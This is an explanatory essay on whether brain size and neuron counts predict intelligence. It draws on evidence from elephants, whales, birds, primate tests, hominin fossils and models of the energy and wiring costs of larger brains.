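The cortex of the one African elephant that Herculano-Houzel and colleagues examined weighed 2,848 grams, more than twice as much as a human's, but had only about a third as many neurons. Its grey matter had 3,661 neurons per milligram, compared with about 21,450 in a human's. If the number of neurons in the cortex determines intelligence, this difference would explain why people outthink elephants.

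The elephant has far more neurons in its cerebellum than a person does, and it isn't obvious why those shouldn't count. The cerebellum connects with the whole cortex and contributes to thinking as well as movement. Before the elephant count, Herculano-Houzel had proposed that cognitive ability depends on the combined number of neurons in the cortex and the cerebellum. On that measure an elephant has about 256 billion and a human about 85 billion, so the elephant should have much greater cognitive ability. After the count, she and her colleagues concluded that cognitive ability depends on the number in the cortex.

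Herculano-Houzel and colleagues had a reason for this. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, which suggests that the two work together in a fairly fixed proportion. The elephant has 45. The researchers suggest that the surplus helps to control the elephant's muscular, mobile trunk or to process its very low-pitched calls. This seems plausible, but they adopted the explanation after seeing the result. The elephant is therefore weak evidence for the revised theory, which was partly designed to fit it.

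### Do pilot whales have more neurons than people?

The long-finned pilot whale, a large North Atlantic dolphin, is a harder test. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) used stereology to estimate the number of neurons in the neocortex of ten pilot whales killed in a traditional hunt in the Faroe Islands. The average was 37.2 billion, nearly twice the human figure from the same method. If the number of cortical neurons determined intelligence in all mammals, pilot whales should be more intelligent than people.

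Herculano-Houzel's group thinks the count is wrong. Whales are descended from relatives of today's even-toed hoofed mammals, such as giraffes and pigs. In 2014, *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* used counts from the hoofed mammals to predict how many neurons whales should have, and predicted only about 3 billion for the pilot whale. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues then applied the dissolving method to half the brain of a minke whale and found 3.2 billion neurons in the cortex. The rule for non-primates had predicted 3.4 billion, while an earlier study using stereology had estimated 12.8 billion.

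They blame the higher figures on undersampling. The earlier minke study examined 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 per brain, so each neuron counted represented about 190 million in their estimate.

A small random sample can be quite accurate, which is why pollsters don't have to interview the whole country. With 198 neurons, the typical random error is about 1/√198, or 7%. That would not make an estimate ten times too high, and certainly not in all ten whales, for which the estimates ranged from 29 to 46 billion neurons. Uneven packing can't easily explain the difference either. Even in the densest piece of the minke's grey matter, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found only 4,510 neurons per milligram, while the older figure of 12.8 billion implies an average of about 11,300. If stereology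 is wrong about whales, the error must be more systematic, such as mistaking other cells for neurons.

The dissolving method could also be at fault, since its count would be too low if the antibody failed to attach to many of the whale's neurons. However, it gave a count of 54 billion neurons in the same whale's cerebellum, about as many as a cerebellum of that mass should have, so it evidently worked there. The two methods also gave broadly similar counts of the non-neuronal cells in the minke's cortex. An older direct count in fin whales, which Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite, gave 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram. That is almost three times their figure for the minke but less than a quarter of the density reported for pilot whales.

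The lower estimate seems more likely, mainly because the group predicted it in advance from other species. But it rests on one minke whale, which is a filter feeder and only distantly related to the pilot whale. Some species also don't fit the rule. A brown bear has about a quarter of the cortical neurons expected for the size of its cortex, and a raccoon has twice as many as expected. Using one method on each half of the same pilot whale's brain would probably settle the dispute.

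Even if the pilot whale does have 37 billion neurons, they might do less than ours. Its cortex has no clear layer IV, which in most mammals receives much of the input from the senses, so it must be wired differently. When both species are measured with stereology, its neurons are also less densely packed than a human's, so signals have further to travel. Minke whale neurons have fewer of the small spines that receive signals than giraffe neurons do, and all the neurons in the minke's cortex contain a protein associated with producing heat. The anatomist Paul Manger, one of the minke researchers, has argued that whale brains evolved to be large partly to stay warm in cold water. Others think that the demands of a complicated social life are a better explanation.

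Whales may also think better than their behavior shows. They have no hands, so they can't make a fire or keep a written record, however intelligent they are. *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality* links larger brains in primates to more complex use of the hands, a skill whales have no way to display. Some bottlenose dolphins do use tools, but the absence of whale technology is poor evidence of how well whales think.

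Mortensen and colleagues acknowledge that the cognitive abilities of pilot whales are unknown. Most of what researchers know about dolphin intelligence comes from captive bottlenose dolphins, which can learn to understand symbols, choose the smaller of two quantities and recognise themselves in mirrors. Manger is less impressed by these abilities, because dolphins have not shown the most advanced understanding of hidden objects, which involves keeping track of an object that someone moves while it is out of sight. But this test was developed for human infants and may not suit an animal that finds its prey by listening for echoes. Researchers have not established whether whales are as intelligent as people.

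### Crows and parrots

Birds provide another test of whether the number of neurons matters more than brain mass. In 2016, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues applied the dissolving method to 28 species and found that songbirds and parrots pack neurons into the forebrain much more densely than mammals do. A blue-and-yellow macaw's brain weighs about 21 grams, less than a quarter as much as a rhesus monkey's, but its pallium, the part that corresponds to the cortex, has slightly more neurons than the monkey's cortex.

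The measures in the table rank some of these animals differently. The minke's EQ uses Jerison's formula and a typical body mass of 6.8 tonnes. The formula describes mammals, so the birds have no EQ entry.

| Animal | Brain mass (grams) | EQ | Neurons in the cortex or pallium (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,619 | 1.3 | 5.6 |
| Long-finned pilot whale | about 3,600 | 2.4 | 37.2 by stereology, about 3.5 predicted |
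| Minke whale | 2,684 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Human | about 1,400 | 7 | about 16 |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 2.2–2.5 | 6–7 |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 | – | 1.9 |
| Raven | 14 | – | 1.2 |

A raven's brain weighs far less than a monkey's, but their neuron counts are fairly close. Neuron count seems to be the better guide to intelligence, because crows and parrots are among the best animals at solving problems and at waiting for a larger reward. But the last column is not a precise ranking of intelligence. A minke whale has about twice as many cortical neurons as a rhesus monkey, and nobody knows whether a neuron in one does as much as a neuron in the other.

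### Do species with larger brains do better on tests?

Robert Deaner and colleagues looked for an answer in existing experiments on primates. Laboratories had tested different species in different ways, so comparing all their scores directly would have been misleading. Deaner sorted the experiments into nine types of task, such as finding a way through a maze or working out which of several tangled strings leads to food, and combined the results. Discover's *What are the smartest primates* reports that his ranking covered 24 genera, or groups of closely related species, and that very few of them did well on one task and badly on another. Great apes were near the top and lemurs near the bottom. This suggests that primate genera differ in something like general intelligence, although the human g factor is derived from differences between people rather than between genera.

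In 2007 the researchers compared this ranking with eight measures of brain size. Overall brain size and neocortex size predicted it best, according to Grand Valley State University, where Deaner worked. EQ did worse. But spider monkeys ranked above gorillas, whose brains are several times larger. In *Bigger is smarter* (2007), Deaner says that some correction for body size is probably needed, because otherwise elephants and whales should be smarter than people and men should have higher IQs than women.

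*Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, a later study of 41 species, similarly found that species with larger brains tended to do better on a short-term memory test and that EQ didn't predict performance. The link with brain size became stronger as the researchers removed species with few tested animals, as one would expect if chance results in small groups had been hiding part of it.

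Evan MacLean and colleagues' *The evolution of self-control* (2014) tested a wider range of animals, giving the same two tasks to 567 individuals from 36 species, including apes, monkeys, rodents, birds and elephants.

In the first task, an animal learned that food was always under the cup at one end of a row of three. An experimenter then moved the food to the cup at the other end while the animal watched. The animal passed if it went to the new cup. *Brain size matters when it comes to animal self-control* (2014) describes how squirrels and gerbils tended to return to the old one. In the second task, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder, which the experimenter then replaced with a transparent one. The animal passed if it still went round to the end, and failed if it reached straight for the food and bumped into the side.

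Species with larger brains scored higher, and absolute brain volume predicted scores much better than brain volume adjusted for body mass. Among primates, species with a more varied diet also scored higher, but those that lived in larger groups did not. The researchers accounted for the fact that closely related species tend to resemble one another. This matters because several great ape species may owe both their large brains and their high scores to a single ancestor.

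The result is somewhat less general than it sounds. Most of the species were primates, and the GIST's *Impulsive Animals* (2014) notes that the Asian elephant, which had by far the largest brain in the study, was something of an exception. *Self-control has a social role in primates*, a 2025 reanalysis of the data, found that only monkeys and apes did better than chance on the cup task. Brain size predicted performance among monkeys and apes (p < 0.01) but not among the other mammals (p = 0.71). However, the cup data included only three species of birds and six of lemurs and their relatives, so the reanalysis could easily have missed a modest ability in either group. The reanalysis is better evidence that the 2014 result depends on monkeys and apes than that other animals lack self-control.

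These tasks also may not measure self-control at all. *The comparative science of “self-control”* argues that they don't support conclusions about how self-control evolved. Psychologists usually use the term to mean giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. An animal at the transparent cylinder only has to stop itself from reaching through the side, which would get it no food, so it gives up no reward.

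Birds make the results even harder to interpret. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that three members of the crow family did as well as great apes on the cylinder task. A raven's brain has about 3% of the mass of a chimpanzee's, so overall brain size doesn't predict this tie. The number of neurons doesn't predict it either, since the chimpanzee has at least five times as many in its cortex as the raven has in its pallium. The task may be too easy to separate them. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* found that even a small songbird did well on it.

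Parrots later did markedly worse than crows and ravens on the same task, despite having many neurons in the pallium and performing well when they have to wait for a better reward. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* considers two explanations. Parrots may be bad at stopping themselves, in which case neuron counts don't predict this skill across birds. Or the transparent cylinder may be a bad test of it. The parrots improved considerably with practice, so at least some of them may have been learning about transparent plastic rather than self-control.

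## What did the growth of the brain do in human evolution?

Three million years ago, our ancestors had brains about a third the size of ours and, at most, a few chipped stones for tools. The growth of the brain since then probably mattered a great deal, but it is hard to show how much it contributed to later achievements such as reaching the Moon. People learn most of what they know from other people, and the human brain reached its present size long before anyone did any science. Intelligence here means whatever researchers can infer from tools and other remains for extinct species, and scores on practical tests for living apes and children.

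### How much did the brain grow?

Brains rot, so researchers estimate their size from skulls, which can last for millions of years. The space inside a skull is only slightly larger than the brain was. Researchers measure it by making a cast and measuring how much water the cast displaces, or by scanning the skull. Many fossil skulls are incomplete, and the two methods sometimes give different results. For one skull from Java, the water method gave 870 millilitres and scanning gave 959.

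Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, give the averages in the table. A chimpanzee's average is 405 millilitres.

| Species | When it lived | Average volume (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | about 7 million years ago | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million years ago | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | about 2.0–1.5 million years ago | 609 | 6 |
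| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | about 1.6 million years ago | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million–110,000 years ago | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 years ago | 1,227 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000–40,000 years ago | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | about 50,000–12,000 years ago | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | – | 1,330 | over 500 |
| *Homo naledi* | about 300,000 years ago | 512 | 2 |
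| *Homo floresiensis* | about 100,000 years ago | 426 | 1 |

Our brains are about three times as large as those of *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species of the famous skeleton Lucy. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, finds that the growth came in two periods. Brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, increased for half a million years, then changed little again until about 700,000 years ago, when the second period of growth began.

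Researchers disagree about whether brains grew gradually within each species or jumped in size when a new species appeared. Tattersall and his co-authors favour jumps. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 285 skulls and found gradual growth within species, which was faster in the later ones. The answer depends partly on how one sorts the fossils into species. The older *Homo erectus* skulls from Sangiran in Java average 917 millilitres, and the much younger ones from Ngandong average 1,148. If they belong to one species, its brain grew, but if the Ngandong skulls belong to a different species, it may have had a larger brain from the start. The 2024 study repeated its analysis 1,000 times with different family trees, dates and, for doubtful skulls, species labels, so its result is probably not due to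 one particular way of sorting the fossils.

### Did larger brains bring better tools?

The first stone tools came from species with brains only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's, and their brains didn't grow noticeably afterwards. *Australopithecus garhi*, whose fossils are about 2.5 million years old and were found near animal bones with cut marks, had a brain of 450 millilitres, practically the same size as that of Lucy's species. Hand axes appeared about 1.7 million years ago, during the first period of brain growth, but toolmakers then did little except refine them for a very long time. Technology matches brain growth best later, with the much larger-brained *Homo heidelbergensis*. Tattersall and colleagues note that throwing spears, tools with handles and purpose-built shelters first appear in the time of this species.

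Neanderthals and the *Homo sapiens* of the late Ice Age had brains of about the same size. Those *Homo sapiens* averaged 1,499 millilitres, slightly above the Neanderthal average, although ten of the later Neanderthals averaged 1,567. Koch, in Scientific American, says that Neanderthal skulls held 150 to 200 cubic centimetres more than modern humans' and asks what use a big brain is if smaller-brained cousins can outcompete you, but this compares Neanderthals with people alive today. Something other than brain size must have decided which species survived, perhaps population size, language, climate or luck.

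### What could the small-brained species do?

*Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until perhaps 50,000 years ago, was about a metre tall and had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a review, credits it with sophisticated tools and perhaps the ability to navigate. Both claims are generous. The tools are mostly stone flakes, which other archaeologists consider fairly simple. Rats also reached the island, and the species' ancestors may have got there by accident, clinging to floating vegetation.

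If *Homo floresiensis* was a dwarf form of *Homo erectus*, its brain shrank more than its smaller body can explain. By the rule for primates in the previous section, halving an animal's weight should reduce its brain by about 17%, which would take *Homo erectus* from 959 millilitres to about 795. The brain from Flores is only 426 millilitres. Brains sometimes shrink for other reasons, and *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* lists birds, bats and hippopotamuses among the animals in which this seems to have happened. Tattersall and his co-authors think it more likely that the species came from ancestors whose brains had never grown much.

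*Homo naledi*, found in a cave near Johannesburg, is even more disputed. It had a brain of about 500 millilitres and lived at the same time as early Neanderthals. No stone tools clearly belong to it. In 2023 Lee Berger, whose team discovered the species, announced evidence that it had buried its dead and engraved the walls of the cave. Critics replied that the bodies could have ended up there in other ways, and that nobody knows the age of the engravings, which later people could have made. If Berger is right, a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's was enough for behaviour that archaeologists usually associate with people like us. So far, the small-brained species are good evidence that making simple stone tools doesn't require a large brain, but the evidence about more difficult behaviour is weak.

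### Did extra brain keep paying off?

The first evidence that brain size mattered is anatomical. The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, and no large part that a chimpanzee's lacks. The human and chimpanzee lines separated only a few hundred thousand generations ago. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, explains why this left little time for complicated new machinery to evolve. If a mutation is useful only in combination with another, the first has to become common before the second can spread. So the genetic change behind the difference in intelligence between chimpanzees and humans was fairly modest, and much of it is visible as brain growth.

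Yudkowsky nevertheless gives most of the credit to better algorithms, meaning the brain's methods of processing information. He argues that the size of an organ can change quickly, so if enlarging Lucy's brain were enough to produce a human, it shouldn't have taken millions of years. Gingerich's figures support the claim that size can change quickly. He finds that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, though most of these changes cancelled out over time. A standard deviation is about a tenth of the average brain size, so if every change had been an increase, brains would have grown by 1.5% per generation and quadrupled in 93 generations, or about 2,300 years. However, a large brain needs a lot of energy and makes birth harder, so growth may have been slow because food was scarce rather than because better algorithms rarely evolved.

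The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were worth very little, the brain would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, and Yudkowsky's main inference is that extra thinking was still worth the energy and that better algorithms made each additional bit of brain more valuable. Similarly, people may spend more on lighting in total when lamps become more efficient, because light has become such good value.

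This doesn't mean that extra brain was worth as much as the brain that came before it. Suppose a brain of size *s* does an amount of thinking *es*, where *e* is its efficiency, and the benefit to the animal is *B*√(*es*), so each further bit of thinking is worth less than the last. If each unit of brain costs *c*, evolution should favour the size that maximises

$$B\sqrt{es} - cs,$$

which is *B*²*e*/4*c*². When efficiency doubles, so does the best size, even though the returns are diminishing. If the benefit rose with the logarithm of *es* instead, the best size would be *B*/*c*, whatever the efficiency, and if it levelled off faster than that, a more efficient brain would shrink. The growth of the brain is therefore evidence against steeply diminishing returns, but it is compatible with moderate ones. Cheaper energy would also have made brains grow. In the square-root example, halving *c*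 quadruples the best size, so cooking could have enlarged the brain without any new algorithms.

Yudkowsky also argues that if each improvement to the brain had been much less valuable than the previous one, progress should have slowed, and the fossils show no sign of this. A mutation that raises an animal's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s* (no longer brain size) has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population. If it does, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size. With 10,000 individuals and an advantage of 1%, the mutation has a 2% chance of spreading and takes about 1,840 generations, or 46,000 years. With an advantage of 0.1%, the chance falls to 0.2% and the time rises to 460,000 years. A large fall in the value of each mutation would therefore have nearly stopped the brain's evolution.

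But those formulas concern offspring. Yudkowsky acknowledges that if people were competing for mates or status, a slight improvement in reasoning might have brought many more offspring. In that case, each increase in brain size could have improved reasoning less than the one before without the gain in offspring shrinking. He also accepts that brain growth seems to have stopped recently. His argument makes it unlikely that human ancestors were close to a point where a larger brain was no longer useful, but it doesn't establish how much better a brain twice the size of ours would think.

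### Could culture explain the difference instead?

No one can build a phone, or even a decent canoe, without relying on people who worked out most of the steps long ago. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Tomasello think this inherited knowledge is the main reason humans have achieved so much more than apes. Henrich gives the example of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in inland Australia in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people, whose brains were no bigger than the explorers', lived well in the same place. Both groups ate the same fern, but only the Yandruwandha knew how to prepare it.

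If Tomasello is right, young children should be especially good at learning from others and fairly ordinary at everything else. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007), a study he worked on, tested this with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each participant did 16 tasks over a total of three to five hours. The physical tasks involved space, quantities, and cause and effect, such as tracking a reward as it moved between hiding places. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

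| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to fetch a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Understanding what someone meant to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, even though a child's brain at that age is about four-fifths of its adult size and more than twice as large as a chimpanzee's. This is good evidence that a larger brain isn't automatically better at every kind of problem.

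The comparison between toddlers and chimpanzees is weaker evidence about what human brains can eventually do, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and had four times as much experience of the physical world. A toddler who matches an adolescent chimpanzee may well be the faster learner. The children also did better on three of the four tasks about cause and effect, so Herrmann and colleagues consider the possibility that humans are distinctively good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

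The social result also depends heavily on one skill, learning from a demonstration. The social score is the average of three parts, and this part, which had only three trials, accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees. Apes often watch a demonstration and then try their own method, which loses them points but isn't necessarily stupid. Using human testers may also have favored the children, although the researchers cite earlier studies in which this made little difference.

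Social skill alone can't be enough, because accumulated knowledge seems to be useful only to a brain that can absorb it. The same researchers point out that dogs outperform chimpanzees on social tasks but do worse on physical ones, and dogs have not developed technology. Chimpanzees raised in human homes never learned to hold an ordinary conversation. Yudkowsky similarly argues that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from one brain to another.

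### Why did science take so long?

People with modern anatomy were living in Ethiopia about 230,000 years ago. Clear signs of symbolic behaviour, such as engraved patterns and ornaments, appear around 100,000 years ago. Writing is about 5,000 years old. Organised science is about 400 years old, which is less than 0.2% of those 230,000 years. Brain size can't explain why science began when it did, because brains didn't grow in the centuries before it.

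Brains might have changed in other ways. Tattersall and his co-authors suggest that the wiring needed for language evolved with our species, but that people only started using it for language about 100,000 years ago, much as birds had feathers before they could fly. This is possible, but dating a way of thinking by the oldest surviving objects is risky. People whose ancestors separated at least 50,000 years ago can all learn to read and do algebra, so the necessary abilities had probably evolved by then, tens of thousands of years before science began.

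The most likely explanation for that delay is that discoveries depend on earlier ones. Nobody could invent the transistor before someone had discovered electricity and written down how it worked. Early populations were also small and scattered, so a technique could disappear when the few people who knew it died. Someone with a talent for physics in the Stone Age would have had no instruments or mathematics, and would have spent most of the day looking for food. Given enough time and help, people then may have been able to understand about as much as people can now, even though they actually understood much less.

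### How could brains and culture have grown together?

Brain size and culture are compatible explanations. A brain that can master 100 useful techniques is mostly wasted in a group that knows only 20, but worth having in a group that knows 200. Larger-brained people would then preserve and invent more techniques, which would make an even larger brain worthwhile. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018), which Henrich co-wrote, presents a mathematical model of this kind. Language would have strengthened the effect by making techniques easier to pass on.

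This fits Yudkowsky's reasoning about algorithms, since anything that made extra brain tissue more useful, whether a better algorithm or a group with more to teach, would have raised the best brain size. It also fits the faster growth that Püschel and colleagues found in later species, because a process that reinforces itself should speed up. But improving food supplies could also make growth speed up, and the model has to explain why brains hardly grew between 1.5 million and 700,000 years ago, when people already had tools to teach one another to make. The combined view is the most plausible one available, mainly because neither half alone explains both why apes can't make use of human culture and why humans don't achieve very much without it.

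### Have human brains shrunk?

The averages in the first table suggest that human brains have shrunk by 169 millilitres since the late Ice Age, or 11.3% of the Ice Age average. Tattersall and his co-authors call this a reduction of 12.7%, but that is the loss as a share of today's average. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* similarly reports a loss of about 10% over the last 10,000 years, and *Shrunken Social Brains?* says that after farming began, brains shrank by more than smaller bodies can explain.

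*When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (2021), by Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues, dated the decrease to only about 3,000 years ago. According to PsyPost's *When and why did human brains decrease in size 3000 years ago?*, they used 985 fossil and modern skulls and looked for when the trend in brain size changed direction. They proposed that people in complex societies could rely on knowledge held by the group, so each person needed a smaller brain. They compared this to ant colonies, which solve problems that no single ant could.

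In 2022 Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data and found no decrease in brain size 3,000 years ago or at any other time since our species appeared. They objected that more than half of the skulls came from roughly the last century, while only 23 came from the period around the supposed change, and from places as far apart as England, China and Mali. Complex societies also arose at different times in different regions, so there is no reason to expect brains to have shrunk everywhere at the same time. DeSilva's group replied in 2023 that brains have shrunk and that only the timing and the cause are in doubt.

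The date of 3,000 years ago looks unreliable because it is based on so few skulls. A decrease in brain size at some point since the Ice Age is more likely, but the evidence for it is a rough comparison. If all 29 Ice Age skulls were male and the modern ones were half male and half female, the difference between the sexes would account for about 70 millilitres of the 169-millilitre decrease. Comparing men and women separately, in one region at a time, would be a better test.

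The proposed causes are even less certain than the decrease itself. Tattersall and his co-authors suggest that thinking in symbols needed less brain tissue than the older way of thinking, but by their own dates, people used symbols for tens of thousands of years while their brains were still at their largest. *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, which models the advantages and disadvantages of brain growth, predicts a loss of only about 20 grams, beginning about 180,000 years ago. Even a real decrease would not mean that people had become less intelligent, since men's and women's brains differ in size by nearly as much today and their average IQs are the same.

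## Why are human brains not larger, and would a larger one think better?

Human brains tripled in size and then stopped growing, most likely because larger ones would have needed too much food, especially in infancy. Signals also take longer to cross a larger brain, but the available models suggest that a brain could be about twice as large as ours, or more, before this delay cancelled the benefit of the extra size. Nobody can test a person with a brain that size, so "think better" here mostly means the performance that these models predict.

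### How much energy does a brain need?

An adult at rest uses 80 to 100 watts, and the brain takes about a fifth of this. The usual figure for the brain's power is 20 watts, but the neuroscientist Michel Hofman gives 15 in *Evolution of the human brain* (2014). Most of the energy goes on signalling, which accounts for 80% of the cortex's consumption according to *The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 Scientific American article by Douglas Fox.

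If a brain twice as large used energy at the same rate per gram, an adult would need about 20% more energy at rest, or an extra 330 to 410 kilocalories a day. Three or four bananas would supply that, which is easy for someone with a supermarket nearby but would be a serious burden for someone who has to forage. The increase would be much larger for babies. A newborn's brain already uses 65% of its resting energy, so doubling the brain would raise the baby's resting needs by 65%, and the mother would have to supply all the extra energy as milk. These figures are probably a little high, because larger brains tend to use less energy per gram (Wang, Shultz and colleagues, 2008, *Functional Trade-Offs in White Matter Axonal Scaling*).

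Heat is less of a problem than it sounds, because blood carries it away and a larger body could pump more blood. Hofman cites a 1995 analysis by Peter Cochrane and colleagues, who concluded that heat and energy supply alone probably wouldn't limit the brain until it was at least ten times its present size. Their analysis considered what a body could supply, but evolution also depends on what resources an animal can spare.

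The best brain for survival is therefore smaller than the best brain for thinking. In the square-root example from the previous section, doubling the brain from its best size for survival brings 41% more benefit but doubles the burden on the animal, leaving it 17% worse off overall. Human brains could have stopped growing for this reason while extra tissue was still improving thinking.

### Did a smaller gut pay for the brain?

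In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive tissue hypothesis. They noticed that humans have large brains and small guts for primates of their size, and that both organs use a lot of energy. Perhaps our ancestors began eating food that was easier to digest, such as meat, so their guts could shrink and leave more energy for their brains.

This trade-off doesn't seem to be a general rule among mammals. Ana Navarrete and colleagues compared 100 species, including 23 primates. *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* reports that, after allowing for fat-free body mass, they found no tendency for larger-brained species to have smaller guts or to have less of any other tissue that uses a lot of energy. Larger-brained species did tend to carry less fat.

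The evidence from fish is better. Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues found that cichlids with larger brains had smaller guts (*Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, 2014). Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues studied guppies bred for large or small brains (*The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, 2015). The large-brained guppies had smaller guts, but they were no keener to feed and no better at digesting their food. A breeding experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison of species because the researchers choose which trait to change, but results from guppies may not apply to people.

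Our ancestors may have supported larger brains by finding more food. In 2016, Herman Pontzer and colleagues measured total energy use and found that humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees, after allowing for body size, which is more than enough to run the extra brain tissue. In older work cited in *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates*, researchers had concluded that the two species use similar amounts of resting energy per kilogram, so another organ must have used less energy to make up for the brain. Energy saved by a smaller gut seems to be only one possible source for a larger brain.

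### Is the birth canal too narrow?

A large-headed baby needs a wide birth canal, but walking on two legs was long thought to favour narrow hips. In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn argued that human mothers avoid this conflict by giving birth early, while the baby's head still fits. A human newborn's brain is a little under 30% of its adult size, compared with about 40% for a chimpanzee's.

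In 2012 Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed instead that pregnancy ends when the mother can't supply the growing baby with any more energy. People can sustain roughly two to two and a half times their resting energy use for months at a time, and women in late pregnancy are already near the bottom of that range. Dunsworth's group also pointed out that human pregnancies are long for a primate of our size, which counts against the idea that babies arrive early. In 2015 Anna Warrener and colleagues found that people with wider hips use no more energy to walk. Human birth is still a tight fit and sometimes dangerous, so the pelvis probably matters, but it looks less decisive than it did in 1960.

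Neither explanation sets a firm limit on adult brain size, because most brain growth happens after birth. Hofman gives this reason for doubting that the pelvis limits human brain size. A newborn's 400-gram brain could in principle reach 2,700 grams if it grew nearly sevenfold instead of a little over threefold. But that would probably mean a longer childhood, with parents providing the food. Among the cichlids Tsuboi and colleagues studied, species with larger brains also invested more in their young.

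### Why does size slow a brain down?

Neurons send signals to one another along thin fibres called axons. If a brain doubles in volume and keeps its shape, every distance inside it grows by a factor of 2<sup>1/3</sup>, so signals have 26% further to travel.

Many long axons are coated in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up signals. A myelinated axon one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) thick carries signals at about 6 metres per second, so a signal takes 25 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres. In the doubled brain, the same route is longer and takes 31.5 milliseconds.

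The speed of a myelinated axon is proportional to its thickness, so an axon 26% thicker would bring the journey back to 25 milliseconds. Its cross-section would be 1.26², or 1.59, times as large, and because it is also 26% longer, it would take up twice as much room. Doubling the thickness of an axon without myelin makes it only about 40% faster, so it would need about two and a half times the cross-section for the same 26% increase in speed.

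So if the doubled brain has twice as many axons, and each takes up twice as much room, it needs four times as much white matter. That won't fit unless the brain more than doubles in volume, which makes the paths longer, which means that the axons have to be thicker still. Suppose a brain has *n* times as many neurons as ours, each with the same number of long connections, and *V* times the volume. Hofman puts white matter at about 35% of the human brain. If the other 65% grows in proportion to the neurons, then

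$$V = 0.65n + 0.35nV, \quad \text{so} \quad V = \frac{0.65n}{1 - 0.35n}.$$

A brain with one and a half times as many neurons as ours would be twice as large. One with twice as many would be 4.3 times as large and weigh about 6 kilograms. At 2.86 times as many, the volume becomes infinite, so no brain could have that many neurons while keeping all its connections and its present delays.

Real brains avoid this by having some delay and proportionally fewer long connections. According to *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness*, most axons are about equally thick across species. A small minority are thicker in larger brains, but not by enough to make up for the distance between the two hemispheres. *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* notes that thick axons also use more energy, even when they aren't carrying signals.

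With fewer long connections, each part of the brain has to do more of its work locally. In *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*, Hänggi, Jäncke and colleagues found a similar pattern among people. In both men and women, larger brains have stronger connections within each hemisphere relative to those between the hemispheres.

### How fast does white matter grow?

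*A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter* (Zhang and Sejnowski, 2000) compared grey and white matter in the cortex of 59 mammal species. The amount of white matter was proportional to the amount of grey matter raised to the power of 1.23, so a cortex with twice as much grey matter has 2.35 times as much white. The ratio of white to grey rose from about 0.06 in the smallest brains to 0.8 in the largest.

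They explained the exponent with a short geometrical argument. Suppose each square millimetre of cortex sends out long axons with the same total cross-section, whatever the size of the brain. The volume of white matter is then proportional to the area of the cortex times the average length of the axons. If grey matter doubles and the cortex stays equally thick, the area doubles and the lengths grow by 26%, which gives 2.52 times as much white matter and an exponent of 4/3. The cortex gets slightly thicker in larger brains, so its area doesn't quite double, and the predicted exponent falls to about 1.23.

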